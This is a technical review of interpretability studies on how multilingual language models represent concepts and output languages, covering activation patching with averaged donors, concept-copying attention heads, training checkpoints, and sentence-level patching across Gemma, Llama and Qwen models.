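| Average for BOOK | (2, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| Average for LEMON | (−2, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5) |

In the additive code, the first number represents the concept and the other two represent the language. Averaging leaves the concept at 2. The language numbers happen to cancel here, but the first number would still be 2 if they didn't.

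In the multiplied code, the second number is a language sign, 1 or −1, and the first is the concept times that sign. A later layer can recover the concept from any single donor by multiplying the two numbers, which gives 2 for BOOK in all four languages. But averaging the four donors gives (0, 0) for both BOOK and LEMON, so no later layer could tell them apart. With five donors the signs cannot cancel completely, but a three-to-two split would still shrink the first number from 2 to 0.4. The averaging test is therefore good evidence against this kind of code.

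With separate codes, each language has its own direction, perpendicular to the others, so nothing cancels when the directions are averaged. The average for BOOK contains each donor language's code for BOOK at a quarter of its original strength, and it is still the opposite of the average for LEMON.

The model's answer then depends on how its circuits respond to weak signals. A single German donor gives a German-to-Chinese circuit a signal of 2, while the average gives four circuits 0.5 each. If the circuits respond in proportion and their outputs add up, "书" still gets 2, but it gets nothing if each circuit responds only to signals of 1 or more.

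Once the patch has fixed the state at "citron" for all later layers, BOOK can reach other positions only through attention. An attention head multiplies the state it reads by a fixed matrix. This step is linear, so it would pass on all four weak copies together. The choice of which positions to attend to and the feed-forward steps that follow are not linear.

Llama 2 also rescales each state to a standard size before a layer uses it, which could partly undo the weakening. In the toy example, the average has length 1 and each donor has length 2, so rescaling would double every copy, and the four circuits together would give "书" a score of 4. A real hidden state also contains many other things that the donors share, so the boost would be smaller.

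The rise in probability is also compatible with separate codes. Averaging can cancel errors across four circuits that make different mistakes, just as it can across four readings of one shared code. Averaging German-to-Italian donors would add no new circuit, so separate codes would also produce the control result.

The success of the single-donor patch is still a reason to doubt that each language has a separate code. The recipient's examples are all French, so if the model relied on a French-to-Chinese circuit there, it would have ignored a German code and the patch would have failed. Separate codes would therefore require Llama 2 to keep German-to-Chinese, Dutch-to-Chinese and other such circuits available in a prompt where none of them is needed. A shared code is the simpler explanation, although the averaging test has not ruled out separate ones.

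Adding donor languages one at a time would test this more directly. With an additive code, BOOK keeps its strength however many languages contribute, but with separate codes, the strength of each copy is divided by the number of languages. The patch should then eventually fail if the circuits respond only above some threshold. Neither result would distinguish a fully language-agnostic space from an English-centred one, since the model could use an average over several languages in either case.

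There is some direct evidence that the language and concept parts of a hidden state add together. *Decomposing the activations of Large Language Models* (Sándor, 2025), a student project at Eötvös Loránd University, applied the last-token patch to Llama 3.1 8B with a French-to-Russian recipient and got the same order of results. It then computed a vector for each output language by averaging last-token states over many concepts, and a vector for each concept by averaging over languages. Subtracting one language's vector and adding another's changed the language of the answer, and doing the same with concept vectors changed the concept. Both changes also worked in a single run.

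But Sándor found no clear pair of subspaces, one for languages and one for concepts. With only 123 concepts and 13 languages, he could easily have missed them. Dumas and colleagues use perpendicular subspaces as an example of how language and concept might vary independently, but the language and concept parts can be additive without being perpendicular.

### The Chinese donor

One of the five donors complicates the averaging result because its input language was Chinese, the language the recipient had to answer in. A fifth of the average therefore came from a state that the model computed while reading a Chinese word for BOOK, which the researchers counted as a correct answer. The model could have copied the word from that part of the average without using any code shared across languages.

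The overlap matters most for the rise in probability. The single donor and all the control donors were German-to-Italian prompts, so neither comparison included a Chinese word. The rise might come from averaging across languages, from the Chinese donor, or from both. The overlap cannot explain why a single German-to-Italian donor already produced BOOK in Chinese.

The appendices only partly address this problem. The graphs for the other models use the same five donor input languages and the same Chinese output, so they have the same overlap. Another graph extends the averaging test to more languages, but the text does not list them, so it is unclear which cases avoid the overlap. Körner and colleagues later used a cleaner design that excluded both of the recipient prompt's languages from the donor prompts.

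### Writing definitions from averaged states

Dumas and colleagues also tested whether a model can use an averaged state to write a whole definition rather than just one word. The recipient prompt gave a few words with their definitions, then a new word to define. The researchers replaced the hidden states at the new word's last token, at all layers, with the averages for a different concept, then had the model write the definition. The donor prompts were either translation prompts or definition prompts in other languages. The concepts came from a list of 200 words for things that can be pictured.

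They used a separate model to turn each definition into a vector, then measured its similarity to the average vector of dictionary definitions from BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary. For comparison, they scored real dictionary definitions, the language model's definition when prompted normally, and its definition when the prompt contained the concept's word in a foreign language. They also scored the word alone, since the similarity score might reward the language model for merely naming the concept.

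In Llama 2 7B, definitions from patched states were as good as or better than those from normal prompting. Averaging over several donor languages gave slightly better results than using one. Translation and definition donors did about equally well, so the state at the word seems to represent the concept similarly in both tasks. Aya 23 8B and Gemma 2 2B showed the same trends.

Some of these tests avoid the overlap in the translation experiment. For definitions in English, none of the donors used English. The translation donors had German, Dutch, Chinese and Russian input words, and the definition donors were in Italian, Finnish, Spanish and Korean. For definitions in French, the definition donors were in Korean, Japanese, Estonian and Finnish.

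The French translation donors are less useful because all their input words were English. The researchers copied states from the input word, so the average combined several English-word states from prompts with different output languages. The result shows that Llama 2 can use an English word's state to define the word in French, but it hardly tests whether many languages share a code.

The definition results make it somewhat less plausible that the model uses a separate code for each language. Such a model would need one mechanism for defining Korean words in French, another for defining Estonian words in French, and so on, in addition to its translation circuits. But similarity scores are coarse, so a definition can score well while missing what distinguishes the concept from similar ones.

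The concepts were also easy. Dumas and colleagues note that they did not study words such as German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods and connected to nature. If a model uses language-specific codes for some meanings, it seems likely to do so for words without a close translation.

### Attention heads that copy concepts

The patches at "citron" show where the concept starts and roughly when it leaves, but not which parts of the model move it. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) identified attention heads that appear to move it. Induction heads, which were already known, help a model repeat text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token that followed it. Copying one token at a time is little use for translation, because a word and its translation often split into different numbers of tokens. Feucht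 and colleagues looked for heads that copy a whole word's meaning.

Their search used words of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". One prompt contained a string of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random string again, so that a model copying the text should write "waxwing" next. In a second prompt, they replaced everything before the repeated string with other random tokens, which left no "waxwing" to copy. They took the output of one head at the position just before "w" should appear, copied it from the first prompt into the second, and measured the change in the probability of "ax" one position later. For a set of words $\mathcal{C}$, each head's score was

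$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}}\left[P(c_2 \mid \text{head patched}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{unpatched})\right]$$

where $c_2$ is the word's second token. A head that copies only the next token would raise "w" but should do little for "ax". A head that raises "ax" in advance is probably carrying the whole word. The set contained 1,024 names and other multi-token entities.

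The highest-scoring heads tended to attend to the last token of the word they were about to copy. This supports Dumas and colleagues' decision to patch "citron" at its last token.

Ablation showed that translation depends on these heads. Feucht and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with their average over ordinary text and asked Llama 2 7B to work through lists of ten words. Accuracy fell on translation, synonyms and antonyms, but the model could still copy English words and nonsense tokens exactly. When they instead ablated the heads that copy single tokens, the model could no longer copy nonsense tokens but could still translate. With 32 of these token-copying heads ablated, it paraphrased a sentence it should have repeated word for word. The separation was less clear in Pythia 6.9B, where ablating token-copying heads also damaged translation.

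To test whether concept-copying heads carry meaning in a form that works across languages, Feucht and colleagues used the translation prompts from Dumas and colleagues. The donor prompt was for translating a word from Spanish to Italian, and the recipient prompt was for translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. They copied only the outputs of the top *k* concept-copying heads from the last token of the donor prompt to the last token of the recipient prompt. They repeated the edit for each new token as the model generated ten tokens.

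When the donor concept was CHILD, the recipient prompt produced the Chinese word for "child". The edit worked best with about 80 of the model's 1,024 heads. Results were similar for Llama 3 8B and for two other language combinations (French-to-English into German-to-Russian, and Russian-to-Spanish into English-to-Japanese), although the strength of the effect varied.

Copying only these heads' outputs transfers the donor concept and leaves the rest of the state, including the output language, in place. The model then produces the donor concept in the recipient's language, which never happened when the whole state at the last token was overwritten. The concept and language therefore reach the same hidden state at least partly through different components.

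Patching function vector heads, which carry information about which task a prompt calls for, changed the output language instead of the word's meaning. Copying their outputs from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one made the model translate the German word into English instead of Russian. The same edit failed to switch the output from Chinese to Italian when the prompts translated from Spanish and Japanese. The function vector heads and concept-copying heads overlap, since the top head of each group is the same in both Llama models.

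Feucht and colleagues conclude that the concept-copying heads output language-agnostic representations. The patching result alone doesn't establish this, because each edit used a donor prompt from a single language pair. The heads might output a Spanish-specific representation of CHILD that a Spanish-to-Chinese circuit then translates. Averaging the heads' outputs over several languages would have made this explanation less plausible, though the averaging test has the gaps described above.

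The scoring was also generous, since it counted an answer as correct if the answer contained the expected word or was part of it. The two studies are not fully independent, because both drew their 200 prompt pairs from the same pool of about 100 concepts, as Körner and colleagues point out.

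## When the shared representation forms in training and which errors patching leaves

Körner and colleagues repeated the averaging test with new words and with donors that exclude both of the recipient's languages. They ran it on 26 checkpoints (copies of one model saved at successive stages of training) to find out when the shared representation forms. The results suggest that it forms early. But native speakers' review of the answers showed that some of the gains from patching had little to do with better translation.

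### More words and stricter scoring

The model was EuroLLM-1.7B, which has 24 layers and was trained on 4 trillion tokens. The study covered 11 languages, three of them absent from the training data.

| Language | Share of training data |
|---|---|
| English | 50%, falling to 32.5% in the last tenth of training |
| Spanish, French | About 6% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 3–4% |
| Russian, Polish | 2–3% |
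| Estonian, Finnish | About 1% |
| Cantonese, Welsh, Swahili | None |

Körner and colleagues took their words from Multi-SimLex, a dataset of words with human translations. They kept only nouns and chose 256 pairs of donor and recipient concepts, covering 398 concepts, so that the two concepts in a pair never share a word in any of the languages. Dumas and colleagues had used 200 pairs drawn from about 100 picturable concepts. The new list is harder because it includes abstract and rare words such as "afterworld".

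Körner and colleagues scored whole words rather than first tokens, with a single expected word for each answer. Accepting dictionary synonyms, as Dumas and colleagues did, proved too generous for this list. For example, the dictionary gave street names for LSD as synonyms for "acid". The model generated five tokens, and the text before the closing quotation mark had to match the expected word or begin with it, so "absence of desire" counted as a match for "absence". Native speakers then identified valid synonyms, such as "foreigner" for "outlander".

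### Three kinds of donor

The patch overwrites the hidden states at the last token of the word to be translated, from layer 10 onwards. Starting the patch at any layer from 6 to 14 gave much the same trend over training, but starting it after about layer 14 no longer worked reliably. Each patch is meant to make the model produce a donor concept such as MILL, and the baseline is the model's ordinary translation of MILL between the recipient's two languages.

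| Donors for a French-to-English recipient | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|
| Average of 42 language pairs, none with French or English | Whether the model can use a code built without either of the recipient's languages |
| English word copied into English | Whether English, the best-trained language, supplies a better code than the mixture |
| French to English, like the recipient | The cost of the edit itself, since only the concept and the worked examples differ |

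The 42 pairs are all the ordered pairs of Spanish, Mandarin, Polish, Russian, Estonian, Finnish and Cantonese. The recipient prompts were for translation into English, Chinese or Russian.

### An early start

The first EuroLLM checkpoint comes after roughly 48 billion tokens, about 1% of training. For most language pairs, patching from many-language donors matched or beat ordinary translation throughout training. Körner and colleagues take this as strong evidence that shared spaces arise early.

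Early in training, however, ordinary translation is easy to beat. By the second checkpoint the model had learned to copy words reliably, and for a while it was more likely to copy the input word than to translate it, even in translation prompts. In the patched run, the model can't copy the donor's word in the recipient's input language, because that word never appears. Feucht and colleagues found a similar order of learning in OLMo-2 7B, where some of the heads that copy whole concepts had first been good at copying single tokens. The pattern was less clear in Pythia 6.9B.

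When the output was English, English-copying donors did best at first, and the many-language donors were close behind. When the output was Chinese or Russian, the English donors did no better than the many-language donors and sometimes did worse. This fits poorly with the English-centred hypothesis, which predicts that English donors should do at least as well as the many-language donors whatever the output language. But the comparison favours the many-language donors, because they average at least 30 prompts for each concept while the English donor is a single prompt. A fairer test would average several prompts that translate from English into other languages.

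The gains over ordinary translation were largest for English output, smaller for Chinese and smallest for Russian. Körner and colleagues suggest that this reflects how well each output language aligns with the shared space. The scoring may also contribute, since Russian nouns have many forms and wrong grammatical forms made up a larger share of the Russian errors. For Chinese output, the model could sometimes have copied the answer, because the donors exclude Mandarin but include Cantonese, which writes many nouns with the same characters. Copying is least likely to explain the Russian gains, because no other language in the study uses the Cyrillic alphabet.

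The input language mattered much less than in ordinary translation, as expected when the patch replaces the input word. Swahili was the main exception, with accuracy that fluctuated between checkpoints.

Körner and colleagues repeated the test on two larger models, with English output only. In Apertus 8B, a highly multilingual model, patching with many-language donors already worked at the first available checkpoint and improved little afterwards. That checkpoint comes after 210 billion tokens, too late to observe the space forming. OLMo-2 7B has a checkpoint at 1 billion tokens, but its training text is English except for what the filters missed. In this model, patching with many-language donors improved during training, but English donors generally worked better, especially early on. A shared space therefore seems to form even when the only non-English text is what the filters missed, though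 more slowly and with a stronger bias towards English.

### Whether language-specific codes come first

In EuroLLM, the many-language and English donors behaved similarly from the start, so Körner and colleagues doubt that language-specific codes form much earlier than shared ones. Experiments on BLOOM, an older multilingual model family, suggest that they do.

Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, identified the 500 neurons in BLOOM-560M whose activity best predicted a concept such as EARTHQUAKE in text from one language. They then fixed those neurons at their typical values for the concept and let the model write from an empty prompt. With neurons chosen from Spanish text, the model wrote mostly Spanish at training step 10,000 and mostly English at step 400,000, still about the concept. The neurons had become much less specific to Spanish,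 though the model may write in English by default when nothing specifies a language.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, found a similar progression in BLOOM-1B by training one dictionary of features on several checkpoints. After 6 billion tokens, many grammatical features responded to a single language, while features at later checkpoints more often responded to several. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) reports that in BLOOM-1b7 the circuits for subject-verb agreement also became more similar across languages during training, quickly for some language pairs and gradually for others.

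Timing could explain part of the disagreement. A language-specific stage at 6 billion tokens would be over or nearly over by EuroLLM's first checkpoint, at 48 billion. In other models, similarities between languages appeared well before 48 billion tokens. Von Rad and colleagues found that fairer tokenizers already gave more similar hidden states across languages after 2 to 5 billion tokens. Leino and Tiedemann found that English and Finnish hidden states began to correlate within 5,000 training steps, or about 10 billion tokens.

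Timing probably doesn't explain everything, because in BLOOM-1B the overlap between languages' most important grammatical features was still growing between 55 and 341 billion training tokens. Grammar may also become shared later than the meanings of nouns. One feature for BOSS, which responded in five languages, was already important in BLOOM-1B at 6 billion tokens.

The point in training at which a shared representation appears also depends on the measure. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured how often a token's nearest neighbours in hidden-state space come from other languages. This frequency jumped between steps 10,000 and 100,000 in BLOOM's 1.1-billion-parameter model. It never jumped in BLOOM-560M, although Riemenschneider and Frank found neurons shared across languages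 in that model.

### The last tenth of training

In the final 10% of training, EuroLLM's translated text included texts aligned across several languages, whereas earlier it had mostly paired English with one other language. The amount of translated text stayed about the same. Ordinary translation improved in this phase, particularly for Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian. Under patching, the model also gave the exact expected word more often, while the share of synonyms stayed steady. Körner and colleagues attribute this to the new parallel data and suggest that small amounts of it could help languages with little text.

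The evidence for that recommendation is weak, because several other things changed at the same time. In *EuroLLM*, Martins, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) cut English from 50% to 32.5% of the data, gave most of the difference to other languages, added much more high-quality text and steadily lowered the learning rate. Any of these changes could have improved translation into Finnish.

Leino and Tiedemann isolated the effect of parallel data by training otherwise similar models with 0%, 1%, 2% and 5% of it. The final models were about equally well aligned. When they steered the models from English into Finnish, the one with the most parallel data stayed on topic best during the first 20,000 steps, so the data may have sped up the early phase, whereas EuroLLM's change came late in training. But their parallel data paired only English and Finnish, so the experiment does not rule out a benefit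 from texts aligned across many languages.

### Why donors from the same language pair can do worse

Donors from the recipient's own language pair did no better than ordinary translation and often did worse, particularly for languages with less training data. If the donor prompt translates "moulin" (MILL) and the recipient prompt translates "jupe" (SKIRT), both from French to English, then the donor prompt is the same one used for the baseline. The model can use the state copied from "moulin" in the donor prompt, so any loss must come from moving that state to the recipient prompt.

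The patch leaves much of SKIRT in place. It replaces only the last token of the word, so if "jupe" takes up two tokens, the first is unchanged. It also starts at layer 10, when information about SKIRT may already have reached later positions in the prompt. The remaining layers then receive MILL from the patched position and traces of SKIRT from others. Körner and colleagues conclude that the patch does not entirely overwrite the recipient's information. The problem may be worse for languages with less data because tokenizers tend to split their words into more tokens, so more of the old word remains.

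Patching from many-language donors causes the same interference, so when it performs as well as ordinary translation, something about those donors must offset the damage from the edit.

### What the native speakers found

Native speakers labelled the patched answers for English and Chinese output, and for 111 of the Russian concepts. Three annotators who labelled the same 120 English answers agreed fairly well (Fleiss' kappa of 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement).

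Near misses, such as "drink" for "liquor", "dress" for "skirt" or "arrow" for "archer", outnumbered completely wrong answers. Overly general words were more common than overly specific ones, as one might expect from an imprecise representation of the right meaning. Whole-word accuracy therefore understates how much meaning the patch transfers.

The scores for ordinary translation were misleading too. In French-to-English prompts, the model translated "femme" as "woman" when the dataset expected "wife", but both are correct. It also left "balustrade" unchanged when the dataset expected "rail", which is defensible. Copying "coin" when the answer was "corner" was a real error, caused by the French word looking like an unrelated English one. Such words are difficult for language models more generally. *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing*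 (2025) tested whether models could classify pairs of words from two languages. Llama 2 was right about 83% of related words with a shared meaning, but only 55% of look-alikes with different meanings.

Patching changed many of these answers:

| Word | Ordinary translation | With many-language donors | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| French "avocat" | "avocado" | "attorney" | The choice between two meanings |
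| Spanish "mañana" | "morning" | "tomorrow" | The choice between two meanings |
| French "tour" | "tour" | "tower" | The model stopped copying |

Körner and colleagues attribute the first two changes to the averaging. "Avocat" is ambiguous in French, but the words for ATTORNEY in most other languages do not also mean "avocado", so the average favours the shared meaning. For "mañana", the patched answer is no better than the original, since both are valid translations.

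The design makes the third change almost inevitable. The donors for a French-to-English recipient never include French, and the recipient prompt contains a different French word, so "tour" appears nowhere in the patched run for the model to copy. In ordinary translation, the model has to infer what "tour" means, while the patched run starts from Finnish, Polish and other words for TOWER. The patched run may be more accurate simply because its task is easier.

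### What is left of the averaging argument

Averaging over five language pairs did better than using one German-to-Italian donor, which Dumas and colleagues attributed to a majority vote among noisy copies of one shared concept. Copying a similar-looking French word cannot explain the rise in probability, since none of the donors was French. Reduced ambiguity might explain it, because German "Schloss" means both "castle" and "lock", and adding Spanish "castillo" to the average would favour CASTLE.

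The control does not rule out that the improvement comes from resolving ambiguous words. Averaging five German-to-Italian donors with different worked examples brought no gain, but all five contained the same German word and so the same ambiguity. Picturable words may be less ambiguous than most, and nobody has measured how much of the improvement comes from choosing between meanings. The improvement is therefore poor evidence for a language-agnostic code, because a model with a separate code for each language could also benefit from clearer input.

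Averaging did not break the translation, which is the stronger evidence. In the French-to-English case, each of the seven input languages contributes a seventh of the average, so a language-specific code for MILL would reach the later layers at a seventh of its usual strength. The patch still worked about as well as ordinary translation, even though neither of the recipient's languages was among the donors. Separate circuits that each need a strong signal would have failed. The result does not rule out circuits whose weak outputs add up, but they would have to combine more languages than in the original experiment. The results for Russian output are the strongest evidence here, because the model cannot produce them by copying a donor word with the same spelling.

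This evidence covers single nouns and is weaker for rare ones. When the output was English, the model translated the most frequent words correctly from early in training, but under patching it almost never produced some of the rarest words. For French and Spanish recipients, patching caused more errors than ordinary translation on the least frequent concepts.

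## Separating the choice of language from the content of a sentence

The patches described so far moved single nouns. Whole sentences are harder to score because an edit can improve a translation either by supplying some of the content or just by getting the model to write in the right language, after which the model generates the content itself. Qian and Scherrer separate these effects by copying hidden states from good translations into bad ones and varying the source of those states.

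### One sentence, translated well and badly

The sentences come mainly from FLORES+, a collection of the same sentences in many languages. If, for example, Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model, translates a sentence well from Hindi to English but badly from Kashmiri to English, the Hindi prompt is the donor and the Kashmiri prompt is the recipient. Sentences qualify based on xCOMET-XL, an automatic score of translation quality.

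This gave 22 pairs of translation directions. In seven, the donor and the recipient share a target language, so a patch cannot improve the translation by switching languages. In the other 15, the target languages differ.

Each prompt contains five worked examples and ends with the name of the target language and a colon. Qian and Scherrer edit the hidden state at that colon, one layer at a time, and only while the model produces the first token of the translation. The model writes the rest without further edits, although later tokens can still attend to the edited position. They compare four donors:

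| Donor | What goes into the bad run | Can it carry this sentence's content? |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | The state from the good run on the same sentence | Yes |
| Shuffled | The state from a good run on a different sentence | No |
| Mean | The average state of all the good runs, rescaled to normal length | No |
| Mean difference | The bad run's own state, plus the average good state minus the average bad state | No |

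The first three overwrite the recipient's state, while the fourth is a steering vector.

### An early switch to English

In six of the pairs, the good run translates into English and the bad run into Chinese, Russian or Nynorsk (a written standard of Norwegian). Qian and Scherrer scored the patched outputs against the English reference translation with chrF++, which measures overlap in characters and words on a scale from 0 to 100. Patching before layer 15 raised the score by less than 2 points. Then it jumped:

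| Donor | Gain at layer 15 | Gain at layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Shuffled | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Mean | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Mean difference | 6.7 | 29.4 |

Depending on the pair, 68 to 94% of the outputs ended up in English.

Patching a state from the matched donor, a good translation of the same sentence, into a bad run moved the output much closer to the correct English sentence, but a state from an unrelated sentence did exactly as well. The patch therefore did little more than make the model write in English, and the model took the content from the source sentence in its prompt. With only the matched donor, the result would have looked like a transfer of meaning. The mean difference also worked, which shows that one direction, the same for every sentence, is enough to make the model write in English.

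Qian and Scherrer interpret the signal as a default lean towards English at this depth, before the model settles on the requested language. The patch alone doesn't show this, because the donor prompts asked for English. If every run carried the same English default at layer 16, copying it would change nothing. The result shows that by layer 16, runs prompted for English already differ from other runs in a way that can determine the output language.

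The better evidence for English as a default comes from runs where the target language is not English. When the donor's target was a language such as Chinese or Hindi, the output mostly switched only from layer 22 onwards. In translations from English into Nynorsk, the logit lens also showed the total probability of English function words (such as "the" and "of") rising from about 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then falling to 3% near the end. The default may extend to other well-resourced languages in Latin script, since in one pair where the donor's target was German, the output switched about as early as it did for English.

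Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) provide independent support for this separation in *Translation Heads*. They corrupted translation prompts either by mixing several target languages in the worked examples or by pairing the example sentences with unrelated sentences in the right language. They then restored attention heads one at a time to find which ones repaired each kind of damage. In Gemma 3 12B, the two groups were mostly different heads, with a Jaccard index of 0.13 between the top 5% of each (1 would mean identical groups).

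When Lasnier and colleagues disabled the top 1% of the language heads, translations out of English mixed several languages, while translations into English got worse but stayed in English. The model seems to need these heads to write in other languages but not in English, as we would expect if English were its default.

Such a default concerns the model's output language. It is compatible with both an English-centred space and concepts with no English bias, because the patch that switched the language carried no concept from the sentence.

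### Content one layer later

The seven pairs with a shared target language, 1,403 sentences in all, test for content. At layer 17, the matched donor raised the score by 1.79 chrF++ points, while the shuffled donor lowered it by 2.35 and the mean lowered it by 0.34. The gap between matched and shuffled donors grew from 0.43 points at layer 16 to more than 4 at layer 17, and it persisted through the later layers.

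The gain is small, but the shuffled donor made translations worse, which suggests that the state now carries information specific to its own sentence. The shuffled donor also controls for a selection effect. Qian and Scherrer chose sentences that the model had translated badly, so almost any disturbance might have raised the average score, but the shuffled donor lowered it.

The researchers found the same jump on Belebele, a set of reading passages with four-option questions in many languages. They took 943 cases in which Gemma answered a question correctly in one language and wrongly in another, then patched the state from which the model predicts the answer letter. Matched donors gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Shuffled and mean donors stayed at about 25%, the same as guessing.

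A further experiment used sparse autoencoders, which describe a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Qian and Scherrer removed the features specific to each matched donor's sentence, keeping those active in at least 90% of the good runs. This improved the donor by 4.6 chrF++ points at layer 16, but made it worse by 3.6 points at layer 17 and by 18.5 at layer 28. Removing an equal amount of randomly chosen features gave worse results at every layer, so removal alone does not explain the reversal at layer 17.

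### What kind of content moved

These results are good evidence that sentence-specific information becomes available at layer 17, but much weaker evidence that this information represents meaning in a language-agnostic form.

In reading comprehension, the patch may carry only the letter of the chosen answer. The correct letter is the same in both languages, so a state that encodes "answer B" would raise accuracy without carrying any information about the passage. Patching from a shuffled donor cannot rule this out, because it would supply the letter for a different question, which would be correct about a quarter of the time, matching the observed accuracy.

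Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, found that the same kind of patch does transfer the letter of an answer. They gave models the same question twice with the options reordered, so that "yellow" was option A in the first prompt and option B in the second. If the last token's state carried the meaning YELLOW, copying it from the second prompt into the first should have left the answer at A. In Olmo 7B Instruct, copying it at layer 24 changed the answer to B. Reordering the options in Qian and Scherrer's donor prompts would show whether the letter also transfers between languages.

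The translation result has a similar weakness. When both runs translate into English, the good run's hidden state may already encode the first English words of its translation. Copying those words would improve a bad translation of the same sentence and worsen an unrelated translation. A state computed from Hindi does help a run with Kashmiri input, so the information crosses between source languages, but a purely English code would be enough to explain this. The edit also lasts for only one token, so it may do little more than improve the start of the sentence.

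In the six pairs that switch to English, the matched donor also produced a larger gain than the shuffled one at layer 17 (36.1 points against 31.8). This doesn't help separate the choice of language from the content, because the score again rises when English words are taken from an English translation.

A more demanding test would take a donor that translates well from Hindi into Chinese and a recipient that translates badly from Kashmiri into Russian, then check whether the Russian improves. None of the 22 pairs can test this, because wherever both the source and target languages differ, the donor's target is English or German, and the output language switches at about the depth where the content appears. The noun patches with averaged donors are therefore still better evidence for shared meaning, though they cover only single words.

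### When other target languages arrive

For most targets other than English, the output switched much less often, and the switch came at layers 22 to 24. With English as the source, a Chinese donor changed at most 44% of Khmer outputs into Chinese. A Swedish donor changed 12% of Nynorsk outputs, and a Russian donor changed 8% of Ukrainian ones.

The low rates may partly reflect the experiment's design. A patch at a late layer affects little beyond the first token, and related languages often begin a sentence with the same word. The five worked examples also still prompt the model to write Ukrainian. The layer estimate for these pairs is uncertain because it is a median over the few outputs that switched language. However, logit lens results support a late choice of language. In translations from English into Russian, the probability of Cyrillic text stayed at 10% or less up to layer 23, then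 reached 38% at layer 24.

This order is hard to reconcile with results on word translation, where Dumas and colleagues found that the output language appeared before the concept, including when that language was Italian. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) reports a similar order for short phrases. In one example, the recipient prompt is for translating "the green car" into French, where the noun comes before the adjective, and the donor prompt is for translating "the red chair" into Dutch, where the adjective comes first.

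In Llama 3 8B, the model still produced the French word for "car" after patches up to layer 13. From layer 14 it produced the French word for "green", from layer 17 the Dutch word for "green", and from layer 19 the Dutch word for "red". Word order therefore changed first, then language, then content. Across three models and three kinds of construction, content always changed last, and word order changed before language in eight of the nine combinations. Word order had a small separate effect, adding at most 10 percentage points to the probability of the expected word.

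In Llama-3.1-8B, a closely related model, Qian and Scherrer locate content at layer 14 and the specific target language at layer 24. The two studies probably disagree because they define a language switch differently. The phrase study scores only the next token, while Qian and Scherrer require at least half of the distinctive letters in the whole output to belong to the new language. A patch in the middle layers could easily produce one Swedish word without turning the rest of the sentence Swedish. If so, English is special partly because the model keeps writing it once it has started.

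### Three models

The order of the stages was the same in the other two models that Qian and Scherrer tested:

| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Specific target language | 24 | 28 | 24 |
| Matched minus shuffled at the English switch (chrF++) | −0.02 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Matched minus shuffled at the content layer (chrF++) | 4.43 | 3.63 | 2.06 |
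| Reading comprehension at the final layer, matched / shuffled | 87% / 27% | 99% / 25% | 98% / 23% |

At the English switch, the gap between matched and shuffled donors is indistinguishable from zero in Gemma and Qwen. In Llama the gap is detectable but is only 1.6% of the total effect. Llama's English signal also builds up over layers 10 to 13 rather than all at once, so the first two stages are less distinct in that model.

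A patch after the final layer always reproduces the donor's answer, so the reading-comprehension figures are less impressive than they look. The informative result is the sudden rise in the middle layers.

### Sparse features do not reproduce the switch

Qian and Scherrer tested whether a handful of dictionary features could switch the output to English, as one direction can. They selected three to seven features per layer in Gemma and checked by hand that they responded to the right languages. They then removed the features of the recipient's language, added those of English, or did both. English output stayed at 0 to 5%, the same as without any edit, and making the edit four times as strong didn't help. The matched, mean and mean-difference donors produced 76 to 97% English output.

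The dictionary describes this direction poorly at layers 15 and 16, where the direction matters. The 50 best features accounted for 80% of the difference between good and bad runs at layer 13, 48% at layer 15, 54% at layer 16, and 76% at layer 17.

Languages other than English seem easier to capture in a few features. In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) looked for features that are active in every sample of a language but not in random strings of tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B they typically found fewer than five per language. Removing the top two made the model worse at predicting text in that language but hardly affected its predictions in other languages. Steering with such features also changed the language of translations in three models, including Gemma 3 4B. But removing the English features had almost no effect at most layers. Wong and colleagues suggest that English is entangled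 with general concepts and therefore spread over many features.

That would explain why a few features cannot switch the output to English. The edit also affects only one position and one token, which may contribute. Qian and Scherrer found the reverse mismatch for closely related languages. At layers 24 and 25, 50 features accounted for 91 to 95% of the difference between Nynorsk and Swedish runs, and between Ukrainian and Russian runs, yet no set of features changed the output language. The full matched donor barely changed it either, so this result is stronger evidence about the last token than about the features.

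The feature results are limited to Gemma in practice. Its dictionary reconstructs hidden states with an error of 4 to 10%, compared with 27 to 55% for Qwen and 45 to 74% for Llama. The feature edits failed in Qwen too, but its large reconstruction error could explain the failure. Qian and Scherrer did not test the edits in Llama.

### Shifting between language averages

The mean difference worked as a language switch at a single position. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models*, applied a similar shift throughout generation in the vision-language model InternVL3.5-14B. They averaged hidden states over 512 prompts in each language, then moved the model's states from the Japanese, Korean or Vietnamese average towards the English one while it described images.

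Each shift was only about 0.3% of the length of the hidden state, but together the shifts turned every answer into English. The 0.3% figure is a little misleading because a shift was applied at every text position in all 14 layers from 14 to 27, so the effects could accumulate. The English answers mentioned about 54% of the objects that annotators had marked in the images, compared with 52% for answers in the original languages.

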